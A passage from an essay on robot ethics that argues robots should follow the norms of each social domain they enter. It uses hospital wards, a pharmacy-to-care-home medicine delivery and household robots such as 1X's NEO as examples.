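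van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, set out a similar procedure for robots that go on learning new skills after they leave the factory. Developers first document what a robot can do and what they still do not know about it. A group of practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders then lists what could go wrong in one particular setting. The group can accept the remaining risk, reject the robot for that setting or demand changes first.

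If the group approves the robot, an organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces it gradually. The people concerned are fairly easy to identify there, and several of them can supervise the robot. They phase out unwelcome behaviour, and the behaviour that remains forms an "authorized envelope" that limits what the robot may learn in private homes. Van Lier and colleagues hold that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Whether the risk is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress.

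They also advise against reshaping a workplace around a robot unless the robot is the preferred option for the job, because this can create extra work and make the place less accessible. Giving robots priority in a hospital's lifts is one such change. Their framework is still a design, and they leave open who would oversee it.

Carreno-Medrano, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Aligning Robot's Behaviours and Users' Perceptions Through Participatory Prototyping*, ran a workshop in which people designed behaviours for a robot in public spaces, then tried them in simulation and on a real robot. Their views of what was appropriate changed as they watched, so a care home should settle disputed rules after a trial, when people have seen the behaviour in question. *LEADOR* (2021) describes a method that involves users and domain experts throughout, from the first observation of a setting to the evaluation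 of the working robot. In one stage, an expert teaches the robot while it interacts with the people it is meant to serve.

Even a well-informed decision needs a later review, because robots change the places they enter. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012), in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, studied a robot that delivered snacks in a workplace for four months. Employees began to treat it as more than a delivery person. Some protected it, and some became jealous. Rules agreed before the robot arrived would probably not have covered jealousy.

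### Attempts in Scotland and in American cities

Real attempts have covered only some of these steps. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) gives a frank account of two such attempts, both with a talking robot that answers questions in several languages.

One robot was for new international students at a British university's support centre. The researchers sat beside the support officers to learn what students asked, and agreed to start in January 2024. Shortly before then, new managers took over and cancelled everything. The researchers spent months winning them over, showing them videos and every dialogue the robot might have, and explaining that they needed only a table. The study went ahead just before the next academic year.

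The other robot was for a Scottish charity's drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers. The researchers proposed putting it in the room where staff and volunteers saw visitors, and the staff immediately said no. After watching a demonstration, the staff were more positive, but they preferred to have it in the lounge, where people could choose whether to approach it.

They also changed its task. A manager suggested that it enrol refugees in English courses, but the staff were reluctant to open their database and the colleges did not cooperate. The robot ended up explaining how to use a bike-hire scheme, because visitors had trouble with the instructions in English.

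The charity got a robot in a less intrusive place, doing something its staff considered useful. This is encouraging evidence for consulting people before deciding what a robot will do. But Ashkenazi and colleagues describe negotiations with staff and managers, not with the refugees, who had the most to lose from a bad translation. The student centre also shows that an agreement is fragile if it depends on one manager.

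Cities have mostly worked on setting boundaries for robots and revising their rules. Glendale can cancel its delivery-robot pilot at short notice, which makes mistakes easy to reverse. But a council vote is a weak substitute for asking the wheelchair users and blind pedestrians who meet the robots. If a city takes affected people seriously, its procedure must also allow for a ban like Toronto's.

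Evidence from care homes is thinner. The people in Draper and Sorell's focus groups never had to live with the rules they preferred.

### One robot on two wards

Mutlu and Forlizzi studied a hospital delivery robot that post-partum staff welcomed and staff in medical units resisted. A designer who treated the hospital as a single domain would have disappointed one group or the other.

The wards worked differently. Pauline Boinot explains in *A robot as a co-worker?* that critical situations were less frequent on the post-natal unit and staff had less need to multitask. A maintenance worker there did not have to move patients and was always available to load the robot with linen. According to Bakadesuyo, staff on the oncology ward found the robot extremely annoying. One problem was that it could not tell whether it had come at a good time.

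Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency department workers are interrupted as often as every six minutes, which raises the risk of errors. A robot that announces "your delivery has arrived" is polite on a calm ward, but in an emergency department it adds to that risk.

The two wards may care equally about patients and courtesy and still need different rules, because only one has somebody free to meet the robot. A few days of watching the staff would probably reveal this difference, which an opinion survey about values would miss.

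Boinot concludes that designers should fit a robot to the unit's working culture instead of to the organisation. Taken literally, this could be expensive, because a hospital with 30 wards and three shifts might need 90 sets of rules. It would be more practical for the hospital to set common rules, such as patients first in the lifts, and let each ward decide a few details like when deliveries come, whether the robot speaks or only flashes a light, and who unloads it.

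### Medicine from the pharmacy to the bedside

Suppose a robot collects a Parkinson's drug for a care-home resident who must take it at 9 a.m. The pharmacy is 1.2 kilometres from the home.

| Place | The robot's role | Norms there | Collision on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Courier for a patient | Wait in turn; prove which order it is collecting; keep the order private | None yet |
| Street | One user of the pavement among many | Give way; stay off dropped kerbs; be audible; show who operates it | Punctual medicine against giving way |
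| Care-home corridor | Visiting supplier | Let residents pass; keep quiet; do not film them | Street cameras and sounds against residents' privacy and peace |
| Resident's room | Guest in her home | Knock; wait for an answer; accept a refusal | Proof of delivery against her privacy |

The pharmacist has to check the patient's name and the drug at the counter, but nobody around the robot needs either once it is outside. Its display should show the operator's name and phone number but nothing about the load. An "urgent medicine" sign would help it get through a crowd, but regular passers-by could soon work out that somebody at the home is seriously ill.

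The robot has to deliver the drug on time while giving way to pedestrians. At 4 kilometres an hour the trip takes 18 minutes. If the pharmacy allows another 20 minutes for giving way and five for the corridors, the robot must leave by 8.17. The pharmacy therefore has to prepare the order earlier so that pedestrians do not have to jump aside. If the robot is still stuck at 8.45, it should alert the pharmacy and the home so that a person can fetch the drug.

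The cameras and warning sounds that made the robot safer on the street become a nuisance at the home's front door. The robot could switch to a laser scanner and drive silently, but it may be simpler for a carer to take the box at the entrance. This takes the carer a few minutes, but the robot then doesn't have to follow the home's norms and doesn't track mud inside.

Suppose the robot does go up to the room. The delivery company's usual proof of delivery is a photograph of the customer with the parcel, which is out of place in a bedroom. Nissenbaum's parameters help find a substitute. The company needs to know only that the compartment is empty. The pharmacy needs to know that the right home received the drug. The nurse may need to know whether the resident took it, on terms the home has explained to her.

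If she refuses it and asks the robot to tell nobody, the domains conflict more seriously. A pharmacist has good reason to want to know if a patient has stopped taking a drug, since this may affect what is safe to supply next. The home has good reason to let the nurse speak to her first. Neither the pharmacy nor the home has the authority to overrule the other, so they need to agree on a rule before the first delivery, for example that only the nurse may inform the pharmacist, and only after talking to the resident.

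The robot should then leave the matter to the nurse. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot may sometimes have to withdraw from a one-to-one exchange rather than stand in for people or institutions that should represent their own interests.

The journey suggests two general rules for moving between domains. A robot should follow the norms of the domain it is in, so it stops making street noises at the door. Information should stay subject to the norms of the domain where the robot collected it, so nothing recorded in the bedroom becomes available to the delivery company when the robot returns to the street. If these rules are not enough, the robot should choose the action that is easiest to undo and call a person.

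### A home that is also a workplace

A robot can be in two domains at once, but rules for crossings are written for robots that leave one domain before entering another. When an older woman receives paid care at home, for example, her living room is also her carer's workplace. She may want the robot to film in case she falls, but the carer may object to working under a camera all day, as one of the Dutch carers in Draper and Sorell's study did.

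When two domains share a place, the usual solution is to base norms on relationships instead of rooms. For example, a robot films a woman while she is alone and stops when her carer arrives, because the carer can then help if she falls. This works in most cases.

It fails if she wants the recording because she is afraid of the carer, since footage that protects her would expose the carer. They could agree on a sealed recording that only an outside investigator may open, but the carer would still be working in front of a camera. Employment law and the bodies that investigate abuse may settle what is allowed. Domain norms alone cannot, because she and the carer disagree about which domain they are in.

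### The strongest party

Norms set locally could easily end up suiting the company that supplies the robots, because it has lawyers, data and employees with time for meetings, while a resident with poor hearing has none of these.

Nissenbaum saw this danger in a privacy principle that the White House published in 2012, which said that companies should use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people provided it. In their comments, several companies treated context as whatever their business model required. On that reading, a firm whose business is selling data sets its own limits. Nissenbaum insists that a context is a social domain, such as healthcare or education, with purposes that no single firm defines. For the same reason, the domain for delivery robots should be pavement traffic, in which a delivery company is one participant among many, rather than "robot delivery".

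People within a domain can have unequal power even when its boundary is drawn correctly. Van Lier and colleagues stress that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives. A care home could pay for an independent adviser to residents, put agreements in writing so that they survive a change of manager, and allow appeals to somebody it does not employ. But someone has to choose the adviser and whoever hears the appeals. Van Lier and colleagues leave the same problem open for the group of experts they propose, since they do not explain who would appoint it.

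Money is another obstacle, as it was in Miami-Dade. This objection remains serious because many care homes and small towns have less to spend than a large county.

### Unjust local norms

The people in a domain can also agree on something unjust. The staff of a clinic might all be content for its robot to serve private patients first, or the shopkeepers and residents of a street might want a patrol robot to follow anyone who looks homeless.

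Walzer's theory is weak here because it makes justice relative to shared meanings, even in a society with castes, provided that its members really share the beliefs behind them. Nissenbaum's comparisons are stronger because they test established practices for fairness as well as for how well they serve the context. But someone still has to apply her test, and people who benefit from a practice are seldom willing to.

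The standard remedy is a common minimum of rights that no domain may set aside, which also gives some protection against a local majority. Araiza-Illan and colleagues offer a candidate in dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety. To bind a robot, these would have to become specific prohibitions. In any domain, for example, a robot might not:

- block the only route a wheelchair user can take;
- lie about what it records or who receives it;
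- force treatment on anyone;
- serve people worse because of their race, religion or disability;
- operate without a responsible person whom anyone affected can reach.

This is still a single code for all robots, but it is short and leaves most conduct to the domains. The harder problem is deciding how much to include. van Lier and colleagues note that a narrow set of values leaves a great deal to interpretation, while a broad set may contain conflicts. The list above has the same problem. It would forbid the patrol robot from following homeless people only if somebody extended it to cover poverty, and shopkeepers would probably oppose that. A minimum can therefore rule out the worst local norms, but it will still allow some unfair ones.

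### Robots for every chore

Most everyday robots have one job, which keeps them largely in one domain, but general-purpose household robots can work across several. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. Its competitor Figure had announced plans to start testing humanoids in homes in 2025. In a single morning, such a robot might put the bins out on the pavement, let in a plumber, help a child with homework and bring a grandmother her tablets.

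A robot that works in n domains can make n(n − 1) different crossings from one domain to another, counting each direction separately, so four domains have 12 crossings and ten have 90. Families won't negotiate a separate rule for each of 90 crossings, so a household robot needs general crossing rules like those from the medicine journey, with special rules only where the stakes are high.

van Lier and colleagues would allow private use only within the contexts for which a robot has been through their earlier stages. This is cautious, but it largely defeats the purpose of buying one robot for everything. Their envelope may also fit homes badly. Staff in a museum or hospital can teach a robot to give way and keep its voice down. They are unlikely to teach it what to do with a teenager's diary or during a quarrel between the parents.

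It might be better to unlock chores one at a time. The robot could fold laundry from the first day but handle medicine only after the grandmother, her family and her pharmacist had agreed on the rules. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots to pets, some of which anyone may keep and some of which require a licence. For a general-purpose robot, licensing each task makes more sense than licensing the machine.

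This still requires the robot to notice when a chore moves into another domain. Bringing the grandmother a glass of water is ordinary housework, but if her son has dissolved a sedative in it without telling her, the robot is taking part in medical treatment she has not agreed to. A robot that saw only a glass of water would wrongly apply the norms for housework, however carefully the family had settled those for medical care.

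Remote operators also complicate privacy in the home. When it launched NEO, 1X planned to let owners book an employee who would look through the robot's cameras and steer it through chores it could not yet do alone. During a session, the home becomes the workplace of someone who may be in another city. The owner has agreed to this, but a child visiting to play has not, and her parents may not know that the house has a robot.
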